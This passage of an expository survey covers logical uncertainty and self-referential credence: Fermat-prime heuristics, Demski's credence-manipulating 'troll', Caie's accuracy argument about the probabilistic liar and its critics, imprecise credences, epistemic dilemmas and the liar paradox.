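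But a Fermat number is not a typical number of its size. Édouard Lucas showed in the nineteenth century that, from F₂ onwards, every prime factor of Fₙ is one more than a multiple of 2ⁿ⁺². The formula gives F₄, which is 65,537, a 9% chance of being prime, but with Lucas's result a single division proves that it is prime. If 65,537 were composite, it would have a prime factor no greater than 256, and that factor would be one more than a multiple of 64. The only such prime is 193, which does not divide 65,537.

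Conditioning on the absence of small factors is one way to correct the estimate. If no prime up to B divides a number, its chance of being prime rises by a factor of about 1.78 ln B. No prime up to 2ⁿ⁺² divides Fₙ, so its chance of being prime is about 1.78(n + 2)/2ⁿ. The sum of these chances from F₃₃ onwards is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 44 times the first estimate.

Boklan and Conway consider this correction loose. Few primes can divide a Fermat number, but those that can seem to do so more often than they divide a typical number of that size, and the two effects nearly cancel. Boklan and Conway compare the primes in a short interval around Fₙ with the numbers there whose prime factors all have the required form, and estimate a chance of at most about 4/2ⁿ that Fₙ is prime. The sum from F₃₃ onwards is 4/2³², just under one billionth.

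| Estimate | Chance that F₃₃ is prime | Expected number of new Fermat primes |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem alone | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Corrected for the absence of small factors | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boklan and Conway's upper bound | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

### Why the credence should be less extreme than the estimate

It would be a mistake to adopt one billionth as a credence, because Boklan and Conway's argument assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly primes are distributed. It also assumes that what holds in almost all cases very probably holds in a particular case, unless there is a good reason it should not.

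Their estimate also depends on a modelling choice. They use the fact that Fₙ is one more than a multiple of 2²ⁿ. Fₙ is also one more than a multiple of 2³ⁿ, and using that fact in the same formula would make the estimate for F₃₃ more than eight billion times smaller. They stop at the smaller power because the larger one needs a wider interval around Fₙ. Still, an estimate that depends this much on a modelling choice does not deserve much trust as a precise figure. They also mention an argument, on Wikipedia at the time, that there are infinitely many Fermat primes. They think it contains a flaw, which they leave the reader to find.

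Heuristics of this kind fail badly when there is a pattern nobody has noticed. For example, if the numbers n² − 1 (3, 8, 15, 24 and so on) were prime as often as typical numbers of their size, infinitely many would be prime. In fact only 3 is, because n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1). This pattern is easy to see, but an agent cannot be sure that all such patterns are.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident that the heuristic for Fermat primes is roughly right, and that if it is wrong she would give a credence of 0.1 to there being another one. Her overall credence in another Fermat prime is then

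0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

So she should be about 99.9% confident that there are no more. Almost all of her remaining doubt comes from the second term, so it makes no practical difference which row of the table she uses for the first. To bring her doubt down to about a billionth, she would have to think the heuristic had less than a one in a hundred million chance of failing. Nobody has tested enough heuristics to know they are that reliable.

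### What checked cases are worth

Mathematicians have found 28 composite Fermat numbers in a row, from F₅ to F₃₂. This is weak evidence that the primes have run out, because the first formula already predicts only about 0.09 primes in that range. If each Fermat number were ten times as likely to be prime as the formula implies, the chance of 28 composites in a row would still be about one in three. Under the formula, it is about nine in ten, so the 28 cases favour the formula over this alternative by less than 3 to 1.

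A claim can hold in hundreds of millions of cases and still be false. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every N from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to N have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and Minoru Tanaka found in 1980 that it first fails at N = 906,150,257.

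Counting successes could never have justified much confidence in Pólya's conjecture. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for an agent who starts with no idea of the success rate. After N successes and no failures, it gives the next m cases a chance of

(N + 1)/(N + m + 1)

of all succeeding. After 906 million successes, the chance that the next 906 million also succeed is only about one half, and it falls towards zero as m grows. The rule also treats the checked cases as a fair sample, when in fact they are always the smallest ones.

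The other parts of the method gave better reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture. If having an odd or even number of prime factors were like the toss of a coin, numbers with an even count would at some point outnumber those with an odd count. Albert Ingham had also shown in 1942 that the conjecture implies infinitely many exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the primes. Nobody had reason to expect those relations. An agent who thought them unlikely had to think the conjecture at least as unlikely, however many cases she had checked.

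Related theorems can also raise confidence in an unproved claim, though it is hard to know by how much. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Their *A Formal Approach* opens with the question of how much the bound should raise that confidence.

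### Gödel sentences

A system F proves that its Gödel sentence G is equivalent to F's consistency, so an agent who knows this and trusts the proof should have the same credence in both and doesn't need a separate heuristic for G. Suppose she has a credence of 0.99 in the consistency of F and 0.50 in G. She will buy a ticket on consistency for 0.99 and sell a ticket on G for 0.50. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so she loses 0.49 whatever happens. She can't blame the loss on limited reasoning, because she has seen the proof that the two tickets are worth the same.

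If all the axioms of F are true, F cannot prove a contradiction, so she should be at least as confident that F is consistent as she is that its axioms are all true. Decades of use without anyone finding a contradiction are further evidence, though the proofs people have written are a small and unrepresentative sample, like the cases checked for Pólya's conjecture before it was disproved. Adding axioms to F should never raise her credence, because if the extended system is consistent, so is F.

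*Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* describes an idealised system that tests statements about whole numbers instead of deriving them from axioms. Over time it would become very confident of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and of PA's consistency if PA is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system collects evidence for consistency without proving it. However, no computable function can estimate how long the system would take to get close to the truth.

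Even the strongest evidence for consistency leaves room for doubt. Similarly, a logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to sentences so that no efficient trading strategy can exploit them, and the probability it assigns to a sentence independent of its axioms approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. An agent's confidence in ZFC justifies confidence in ZFC's Gödel sentence, but it gives her no reason to favour the continuum hypothesis or its negation. She also can't check individual instances of the hypothesis, the way she could for a claim about Fermat numbers.

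Gödel argued in 1947 that the axioms describe a definite reality in which the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and that its independence shows only that the description is incomplete. He suspected the hypothesis was false. An agent who agrees that it is either true or false can look for evidence in what it implies and in how plausible stronger axioms are. The Gödel sentence G gives Gödel's position some support, since it is independent of the formal system F and yet has a truth value.

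Joel David Hamkins argued in 2012 that there are many equally legitimate conceptions of set, each with its own universe of sets. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others. Mathematicians know a great deal about how to build both kinds, and Hamkins considers this knowledge the answer to whether the hypothesis is true. He argues that they could not accept an axiom that settled the hypothesis as obviously true, because it would conflict with their experience of universes where the opposite holds. On this view, there is no further fact about the hypothesis to be confident about.

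An agent who is unsure whether there is a fact about the hypothesis can divide her credence. Suppose she is 60% confident that there is a fact, and thinks that if there is, the hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true. She then has a credence of 0.18 that it is true, 0.42 that it is false, and 0.40 that it is neither. The first two add up to only 0.60, which would break the axioms of probability if the hypothesis had to be either true or false. But she thinks it might be neither, so on Williams's view she has done nothing wrong. A ticket that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise is worth 0.18 to her. If she also gets her money back when there is no fact, the ticket is worth 0.30.

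### How someone can manipulate a credence with true theorems

So far the agent has found her own evidence. Suppose instead that someone else, whom Demski calls a "troll", chooses which theorems to show her. He never lies, but he can push her credence in an undecided claim as high or as low as he likes.

The simplest version of the result, which Demski attributes mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes four things about the agent: an algorithm can compute her credences; they are coherent with respect to "and", "or", "not" and "if"; she gives no theorem a credence of 0; and when she learns a theorem, she conditionalizes on it.

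Suppose the troll wants to lower her credence in a claim x. He looks for a theorem t that she would consider no more than 50% likely if x were true. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise the test "Is this sentence more than 50% likely, given x?" would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. He then shows her "if x, then t", which is provable because t is.

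If an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of x and t and considers them unrelated, the four combinations of true and false each have a credence of 0.25. Learning "if x, then t" rules out the combination in which x is true and t is false, leaving 0.25 for x out of a total of 0.75. Her credence in x drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. A troll can halve the odds again by showing her another theorem of this kind, and after ten rounds her credence in x is below 0.001. He can raise it in the same way by showing her surprising consequences of "not x".

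Each of these updates resembles good reasoning. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom of choice to show that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The troll's implications are less informative, because x has nothing to do with why t is true. If he showed the agent t itself, her credence in x would return to 1/2.

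The agent in the theorem takes in only the statement "if x, then t", not its proof. A human reader might notice that the proof never uses x, although a troll could disguise this. Demski also reports a suggestion that the agent should take account of how the troll selects theorems, just as a visitor to a ball pit draws different conclusions about the colours if someone is choosing which balls to show her. He had not found a good way to model this selection. In a follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), he argues that the troll doesn't need theorems strong enough to halve the odds, so even a troll with less computing power could succeed.

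Demski's main version uses a different agent, who updates on the fact that t is provable and accepts that PA proves only truths. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), he called that agent a highly questionable model of limited reasoning. The simpler version doesn't depend on that agent. Demski was less concerned about malicious trolls than about agents who troll themselves by looking at theorems in a misleading order. An agent could reduce this risk by searching for consequences of "not x" as hard as she searches for consequences of x.

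Two years later, Sam Eisenstat found starting credences that a troll cannot exploit in this way. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes them. The agent imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time. Nature draws each at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance, and skips any that contradict earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When the agent sees a proof of a sentence, she updates on nature having announced it at that point in the sequence, not just on its truth.

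This limits how far the troll can move the agent's credence in x. However many implications he reveals, x could still be the next announcement, so her credence cannot fall below the chance of drawing x. It also cannot rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not x". If both chances are 0.01, her credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until the announcements settle x. Her credences also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order.

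The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) pointed out that the chances of all the sentences must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. A troll can push the agent's credence in any of the others beyond those bounds. The agent also never learns that someone is choosing what she sees. After a thousand theorems chosen to count against x, she still expects the next one to be a random draw from the same distribution.

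## How confident to be in a claim that your own confidence makes false

No credence is stable in the probabilistic liar, π, or in Alice's promotion under her original boss. An agent who considers such a claim has to give something up, and philosophers disagree about what.

### Why no coherent credence fits

Suppose an agent is coherent and always knows whether her credence in π is below one half. She can prove that π is equivalent to the claim that her credence in π is below one half, so coherence requires her to have the same credence in both.

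If her credence in π is below one half, she is certain that it is below one half. She must then also be certain of π, so her credence in π is 1, which is a contradiction. If her credence in π is at least one half, she is certain of that. She must then be certain that π is false, so her credence in π is 0, which is also a contradiction. Therefore no such agent can exist.

Michael Caie published a version of this argument in 2013. As Schechter explains in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Caie's version requires only that the agent be more than 50% confident of whichever claim about her credence is true, not that she be certain of it. This is still a demanding requirement, because she has to distinguish perfectly between credences just above one half and those just below it.

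Logicians meet the same conflict when they try to write rules for credences about credences. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, combine ordinary logic and arithmetic with the usual rules of probability, and add the rule that every theorem of the system has probability 1. This system is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that an agent who is certain of something is also certain that she is certain of it.

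The proof uses a sentence λ that is true if and only if the agent is not certain of λ. Suppose she is certain of λ. By the new axiom, she is certain that she is certain of λ, so she is certain that λ is false. A coherent agent cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so she is not certain of λ. But then λ is true, and the system has proved it, so she must be certain of λ, which is a contradiction.

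The last step works only if introspection is itself an axiom, because otherwise the proof does not make λ a theorem. An agent who always knows when she is certain, but does not treat this as a law, may therefore avoid the contradiction about λ. She cannot avoid the one about π in this way, because that contradiction requires only that she knows which side of one half her confidence is on. Cieśliński and colleagues show that one can consistently add the converse axiom, that an agent who is certain that she is certain of something is certain of it.

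### Caie's argument from accuracy

Caie responded by keeping introspection and giving up coherence. He argued that an agent who cares about accuracy should have credences in π and its negation that add up to more than 1.

A common measure of inaccuracy is the mean squared distance between an agent's credences and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has an error of (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains. If she had 0.5 in each, her error would be 0.25 either way. According to the usual accuracy argument for coherence, any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower error, whichever claims turn out to be true.

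The comparison assumes that the facts stay the same when the credences change, which is true of rain but not of π. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in π and 1 in its negation would increase her error by moving to 0.25 and 0.75. Her error would rise from 0.125 to 0.5625, because π is false when her credence in it is 0.5 and true when it is 0.25. If the truth value of π stayed fixed, the same move would lower her error, from 0.125 to 0.0625 if π is false and from 0.625 to 0.5625 if π is true.

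Caie therefore proposed that the agent should look only at the error she would have if she held the credences in question. Let x be her credence in π and y her credence in not-π. If x is at least one half, π is false and her error is

(x² + (1 − y)²)/2

This is smallest when x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it equals 1/8. If x is below one half, π is true and her error is

((1 − x)² + y²)/2

Since 1 − x is now more than 1/2, this is always more than 1/8, although it approaches 1/8 when y = 0 and x approaches 1/2 from below. The best pair is therefore 1/2 and 1.

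A coherent agent must set y = 1 − x. The error is then x² when x is at least 1/2 and (1 − x)² when x is below 1/2. It is smallest when x and y are both 1/2, where it equals 1/4, twice the error of Caie's pair.

| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | Is π true? | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 |

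The winning credences make some sense. The agent is certain that π is false, and she is right. She would like to lower her credence in π to 0, but any credence below one half would make π true, so she stops at one half. She is also certain, correctly, that her credence in π is at least one half, since that claim is equivalent to not-π. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie found that the same pair of credences wins under a wide class of other error measures.

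### What else the rule would require

Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's rule has much stranger consequences than this one. One of them undermines Caie's reason for giving up coherence, which was to save introspection. The example is a sentence that is true if and only if the agent's credence in it is at most one half. If her credence is x, her squared error is (1 − x)² when x is at most one half and x² when it is higher, so the best credence is exactly one half, which makes the sentence true. An agent who follows the rule therefore loses introspection, because she is only 50% confident that her credence is at most one half when it is.

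The rule can also require negative credences. For example, suppose a sentence is true if and only if the agent's credence in it, x, lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. Inside that range the sentence is true and the squared error is more than 1/4. Outside it the sentence is false and the squared error is x², which is smallest at −1/4, where it is 1/16. One can forbid credences below 0, but accuracy would not justify that restriction, and accuracy was supposed to justify the rules.

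The rule even allows an agent to give two wordings of the same claim different credences. "π or 1 = 0" is true exactly when π is, as any competent agent can see. If the agent's task is to set credences in these two sentences, the rule requires a credence of 1/2 in π, which makes π false, and 0 in "π or 1 = 0". Her error is then 1/8, whereas it would be 1/4 if she gave both sentences a credence of 1/2.

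Finally, the rule's verdict depends on the measure of error. Campbell-Moore's example is a sentence δ that is true if the agent's credence in δ is at most 0.5. It is also true if her credence in δ is at most 0.6 and her credence in not-δ is at least 0.2. Otherwise it is false. There are two serious candidates:

| Credence in δ | Credence in not-δ | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
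| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Squared error favours the second row. Absolute error favours the first, and so does the logarithmic score, by about 0.35 to 0.37. Many philosophers reject absolute error because it can reward an agent for reporting something other than her real credence, but the logarithmic score doesn't have this defect. The usual argument for coherence avoids this disagreement between measures, because a wide range of them lead to the same conclusion. A defender of Caie's rule would have to show that one measure is correct, or let the right measure vary with the agent or the situation.

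Campbell-Moore also proves that if the language can express enough conditions on credences, then for almost any pair of credences that is close enough to being right, there is a sentence for which Caie's rule requires exactly that pair. Someone who accepts the rule already expects odd sentences to require odd credences, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. The failure of introspection is harder to accept, because the rule was meant to suit an agent who knows her own credences.

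### Being right by changing the facts

Caie's rule is to choose a credence as one would choose an act, by its results. A case in Greaves's 2013 paper shows how this can go wrong. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her.

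If Emily believes her eyes, q is 1 and each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, her error on that claim is 1, but all ten will come out and she can be certain of this, so her total error is only 1. Under the rule, she should therefore deny what she can plainly see. With these chances, denying it gives a lower expected error whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

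Most people would say that Emily should believe there is a child in front of her, however this affects her other opinions. A defender of the rule could restrict it to sentences like π, which are about the agent's own credence. They would then have to explain why an agent may gain accuracy by changing the facts in that case but not in Emily's.

The rule can also pull an agent away from a stable credence when she has one. Alice's flexible boss promotes her with chance 1 − 0.8c, where c is her credence that he will, and the stable credence is about 0.556. Her expected squared error works out at

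1 − 2.8c + 2.6c²

which is smallest at about 0.538. At that credence her chance of promotion is about 0.569. If she followed the rule, she would hold a credence of 0.538 in something she knew to be 56.9% likely, in return for an expected error of 0.2462 instead of 0.2469.

The rule looks better in a case that Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, adapts from Greaves and William James. James is stuck in the Alps and can escape only by jumping a chasm. His chance of making it equals his credence x that he will. Every credence is stable, but his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Accuracy therefore gives him a reason to be certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, but it doesn't favour either. Bowen notes that one could instead say that every credence is rational, because each matches the chance,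 or that only certainty of success is, because only that guarantees his escape.

### Judging credences from where the agent stands

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's rule and, like Konek and Levinstein, distinguishes the error of adopting a credence from the error of having it. Adopting a credence may change the facts. To judge whether a credence is good to have, the agent should hold fixed what she now takes the facts to be.

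There are two ways to do this, and they lead to different credences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/3 in π and 2/3 in not-π. Caie's rule would change these to 1/2 and 1. If she instead weighs the possible errors by her present credences, a credence of 1/3 in π has the lowest expected squared error, so she should keep her credences. Under the second method, any coherent agent may keep her credences.

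Campbell-Moore thinks this test is too lenient. Her example is Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences can be coherent, and by this test they are as accurate as she could want. But she is badly wrong about her own credence, and the test cannot penalize that error.

She prefers a test in which agents use what they know about their own credences. An agent who knows that her credence in π is 1/3 knows that π is true, so the most accurate credences are 1 in π and 0 in not-π. Once she adopts them, π is false, and the most accurate credences are 0 in π and 1 in not-π. Adopting those makes π true again, so she keeps switching between the two without end.

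Caie's pair fails this test because an agent who is certain that π is false yet half believes π is not representing the facts as well as she could. But the test also rejects every other precise credence, so it leaves her none to settle on. For agents who are unsure of their credences or of ordinary facts, Campbell-Moore extends the test by averaging the error over the situations the agent considers possible. She assumes a model of those situations and doesn't try to derive it from accuracy.

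### Being unsure of your own credence

The cycle starts because the agent knows exactly what her credence is; an agent who doesn't know this can be coherent. Suppose her credence in π is c. Since π is equivalent to "my credence in π is below one half", c is also her credence in that claim. If c is 0.3, her credence is below one half, but she is only 30% confident that it is. If c is 0.8, her credence is above one half, but she is only 20% confident that it is one half or more. A coherent agent can therefore be at most 50% confident in the truth about whether her credence is below one half, and she reaches 50% only when c is exactly 0.5.

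That would be an odd state of mind for someone with a credence of 0.99, but it is natural for someone with a credence of about one half. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are just above one half or just below it. A person who thinks hard about π and ends up at around 0.5, unsure which side of one half she is on, has broken no rule of probability. To be coherent, she must be unsure of something she probably wouldn't have known anyway. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their results agree with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues on quite different grounds that we are not always in a position to know our own states of mind.

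Egan and Elga similarly hold that a rational agent never believes she is an anti-expert, meaning someone whose opinion is reliably wrong. Take, for example, a driver who always misjudges which way to turn at a junction. If she believed this about herself, and knew that she thought the road was to the left, she would have to conclude that it was to the right.

Philosophers have suggested different responses for such a driver when a doctor tells her that a drug has made her an anti-expert. In 1987, Sorensen advised her to refuse to believe the doctor. Earl Conee and Reed Richter advised her to suspend judgment about which way to turn, even though she may know that if she suspends judgment, the right way is left. An agent who considers π has no doctor to doubt, so if she wants to remain coherent with a single credence, she is left to doubt her own opinion.

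This response is probably the best one for a person, since it requires giving up little. It is less convincing for an agent who can look up her credences in an exact record. If the record shows 0.5 and she has no reason to distrust it, she cannot reasonably remain undecided whether her credence is below one half.

### Suspending judgment

Another response is to deny that the agent's credence must be a single number. Philosophers call a credence imprecise if a range or set of numbers represents it. Campbell-Moore shows that a range can pass her test when no single number can. Suppose the agent's credence in π is the full range from 0 to 1. Then it is neither true nor false that the agent's credence is below one half, so π is neither true nor false. Scoring such a sentence as 0 gives the bottom of the range and scoring it as 1 gives the top, so the test returns the range the agent started with.

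This approach gives up some ordinary logic and probability. The agent is not certain that a paradoxical sentence λ is either true or not true, because its credence in "λ or not λ" is also the full range from 0 to 1. A range this wide is not very informative either. An agent might have the same credence in a claim it knew nothing about, but here it knows exactly what would make π true.

Bowen develops a different version, in which the agent should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar. If belief is all or nothing, suspending judgment on a claim means neither believing nor disbelieving it. It is less clear what it means for someone with credences. It cannot just mean having a credence of 0.5, because most people have that credence that a fair coin will land heads, and they have quite definite opinions about the coin.

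Bowen represents suspended judgment by a set of credences, which as a whole describes the agent's attitude. Her account starts from comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, and an agent can compare some claims but not others. If one member of the set ranks π above a certain coin toss and another ranks it below, the agent has no opinion about which is likelier. There is no hidden fact about which member is really the agent's. The agent definitely lacks this comparison, so suspending judgment is a definite attitude.

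Whether this solves the problem depends on what "my credence is below one half" means for an agent whose credences range from, say, 0.3 to 0.7. If it means that all of those credences are below one half, it is false of her, so the liar is false. She can work this out, which seems to give her a reason to disbelieve the liar instead of suspending judgment. If the claim has no settled truth value for such an agent, suspending judgment fits much better. Bowen treats the probabilistic liar as a case of indeterminacy, which favours the second reading.

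The response also faces what philosophers call a revenge problem, a new paradox built from the solution to the old one. One can write a sentence that is true if and only if the agent either has a credence below one half in it or suspends judgment about it. If she suspends judgment, the sentence is true and she knows it. If she is confident either that it is true or that it is false, she is wrong.

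Bowen argues that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude to the revenge sentence. She represents this attitude with a set of sets of credences, where there is no fact about which of the sets is the agent's. One can then write a further sentence about having an indeterminate attitude, and Bowen responds with a further level of indeterminacy. She accepts that this sequence has no end. Because each new sentence gets the same type of answer, the account at least covers all of them. But it also requires an unlimited number of attitudes, and it is hard to say what most of them would be like to have, or how someone could tell which one she had. Bowen defends using different attitudes for the original sentence and its revenge version by arguing that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different responses.

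### "I do not believe this sentence"

The paradox arises even without numerical degrees of confidence. Suppose an agent who knows what she believes considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believes it, she also believes that she believes it, and she can see that these two beliefs contradict each other. If she doesn't believe it, she believes that she doesn't. That is what the sentence means, so she believes it after all.

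Suspending judgment about the sentence does not help, because someone who suspends judgment does not believe it. Rejecting the sentence fails for the same reason. The driver at the junction could get rid of her reliably wrong opinion by having no opinion, but having no opinion about this sentence is exactly what puts an agent in trouble.

One way out is to deny that an agent must either believe the sentence or not believe it. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, argues that anyone who gives up ordinary logic to solve the liar paradox should also be willing to give it up for claims about beliefs. Many who give it up say that the liar sentence is neither true nor false, or that one cannot assert that it is either. Caie argues that the standard accounts of what attitude such a person should have to the liar sentence bring back the paradoxes about belief. For example, if the advice is always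 to reject paradoxical claims, an agent who rejects "I do not believe this sentence" does not believe it, and she can tell that she does not.

Caie proposes instead that if the sentence has some status other than plain truth or falsity, then the claim that a rational agent believes it should have that same status. She can then keep the principles that her beliefs should be consistent and that she should know what they are. He extends the proposal to credences.

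It is not obvious that a mind could be in such a state. If each belief were a separate item stored in the head, there would seem to be a definite fact about whether a given belief was there. Caie thinks his view may be incompatible with that account of belief, depending on how some disputed questions are resolved. His view fits more easily with the idea that a person has one overall picture of the world, and that ascribing a belief to her partly describes that picture. The proposal therefore appeals mainly to people who already accept this view of the mind and have already given up ordinary logic because of the liar paradox.

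On a less radical view, there is a fact about what the agent believes, and the indeterminacy lies in the rules. The rules of consistency and introspection conflict here, and there are several ways to resolve the conflict. A set of attitudes can be permissible under one resolution but not another. If no single resolution is the correct one, it is indeterminate whether those attitudes are permissible, and the agent is not definitely doing anything wrong, whatever she does.

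Supporters of this view compare the agent's situation to a colour patch on the border between red and orange. It may be indeterminate whether the patch is red, but nobody needs to posit a new colour or a new state of mind to explain this. The view therefore avoids the endless series of new attitudes. Its drawback is that it gives the agent no advice, because none of the attitudes open to her is definitely permitted, and learning that her position is indeterminate does not tell her which one to take.

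### When every attitude is wrong

Some philosophers think the agent has no acceptable option. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, argues that there are epistemic dilemmas, in which requirements on belief conflict and a person does wrong whatever she does. Paradoxical sentences are obvious candidates. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, mentions one from Thomas Brouwer, "I reject this proposition", before turning to conflicts that involve no paradox. If you reject the proposition, you have rejected something true, and if you don't, you have failed to reject a falsehood you could easily have recognised.

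The conflict is interesting only if it comes from the rules themselves. A person whose brain makes her believe the opposite of everything she believes is bound to be inconsistent, but this is no objection to a rule against inconsistency. A healthy mind, however, runs into the same trouble with "I do not believe this sentence" by trying to follow the rules.

Ordinary cases provide some independent support. In an example from Leonard and Cariani's *Normative indeterminacy in the epistemic domain*, a student called Anna has worked out that a complicated formula is a tautology. Her professor then tells her that before the exam somebody slipped her a drug that impairs people's ability to solve logic problems. Anna seems required to be certain of the formula, because it really is a tautology, and also to doubt it, because of the news about the drug. If these demands can conflict without self-reference,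 it is less surprising that they conflict over π. Hughes's *Epistemic Dilemmas* surveys seven kinds of situation in which such conflicts appear to arise, along with ways of explaining them away.

The usual objection is that rationality cannot require the impossible, so if no agent could satisfy all the rules, perhaps one of them is not a rule of rationality. Anyone who makes this objection must say which rule to drop, which for π means choosing between coherence and introspection again. A defender of dilemmas can reply that the rules describe an ideal, and that it may be impossible to satisfy them all together.

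Even in a dilemma, some credences are better than others. A coherent agent who is certain of π, or certain of its negation, has a mean squared error of 1, while one with credence 0.5 has an error of 0.25. No coherent agent can judge more accurately which side of 0.5 her own credence is on. So she has good reason to stay near 0.5, even if she thinks she can't be fully rational there. This matters most to an agent who needs a single number and so can't use "indeterminate" as her answer.

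### A paradox about the rational credence itself

Schechter shows that a paradox also arises if the agent sets her own credence aside and asks what credence an ideally rational agent would have. This paradox needs only very weak assumptions.

According to a natural principle, your credence in A should be r on the supposition that the rational credence in A is r. Many philosophers reject this principle, partly because of a problem that Elga raised. Learning what your credence should have been gives you new evidence, which may make a different credence rational. Schechter uses only the case where r is 0, and the problem does not arise in that case because conditionalizing can never raise a credence from 0.

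This special case amounts to the principle that 0 is the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0." For example, it would be absurd to have any confidence in the claim "It is raining, and the rational credence that it is raining is 0."

Let S be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "the rational credence in S is 0". The principle implies that the rational credence in "S, and the rational credence in S is 0" is 0. The second half of that conjunction is equivalent to S, so the whole conjunction is also equivalent to S. The rational credence in S is therefore 0. But that claim is equivalent to S, so we have proved S, and the rational credence in something we have proved cannot be 0.

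The proof doesn't assume that the agent knows her own credence, so it still applies if she is unsure of it. It also doesn't use the principle that every claim is either true or not true, or the method of proving a claim by refuting its negation. These are the steps that people most often reject in the liar paradox, but rejecting them doesn't directly block this argument. Anyone who takes that approach has to add something about rational credence.

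Accepting the contradiction does not help much either, because Schechter gives a companion argument with a worse conclusion. For any claim X, even the claim that the moon is made of cheese, take a sentence C that is equivalent to "the rational credence in C equals the rational credence in 'C and X'". A principle similar to the one above then implies that the rational credence in X is 1.

Every remaining response has a drawback. One could give up the principle about credence 0, but it is so weak that rejecting it comes close to rejecting any principled link between an agent's credences and her opinions about which credences are rational. One could reject the step from "S and S" to S, as some logicians do, but few steps in logic look safer. Or one could arrange rational credences in a hierarchy, as in languages that exclude self-reference, but then no single rational credence would behave normally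 for every sentence of the language.

Schechter also considers restricting the principle to sentences that have a rational credence and denying that S has one. Some apparently meaningful sentences would then have no rational credence. Someone who has already concluded that no credence in π is permissible will find this easier to accept than someone who still hopes to find the right one.

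## How to treat a sentence that is neither stably true nor stably false

The plain liar sentence, L, is true if and only if it is not true, regardless of anyone's credence in it. The remedies for the probabilistic liar therefore don't help here, and an agent can't attribute the paradox to poor knowledge of her own mind. Her attitude toward L should depend on which step of the paradoxical argument she rejects.

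### Seven steps to a contradiction

Caie derives the contradiction in eleven lines, which condense to seven steps:

1. L holds if and only if L is not true.
2. Either L is true or L is not true.
3. Suppose L is true. Then L holds, because things are as a true sentence describes them.
4. By step 1, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition.
5. Suppose instead that L is not true. By step 1, L holds.
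6. Then L is true, because a sentence is true if things are as it describes them. This contradicts the new supposition.
7. Both alternatives in step 2 lead to the same place, so L is both true and not true.

| Step given up | Who gives it up | What they say about L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designers of languages without self-reference | The language contains no such sentence |
| 2 | Hartry Field | They accept neither L, nor not-L, nor "L or not-L" |
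| 3 | Some defenders of classical logic | Not-L, although L is true |
| 6 | Other defenders of classical logic | L, although L is not true |
| 7 | Supervaluationists | "L or not-L", but neither half of it |
| None | Graham Priest | Both L and not-L |

In classical logic, the standard kind, "A or not A" always holds and a contradiction implies everything. Its defenders have to give up one of the two rules about truth, and both choices have odd results. If they give up step 6, steps 3 and 4 still prove that L is not true. L then holds by step 1, so the agent has to say "L, but L is not true". If they give up step 3 instead, the agent can still prove that if L holds, it is true. But if L holds, it is also not true, so L does not hold, and step 1 then implies that L is true.

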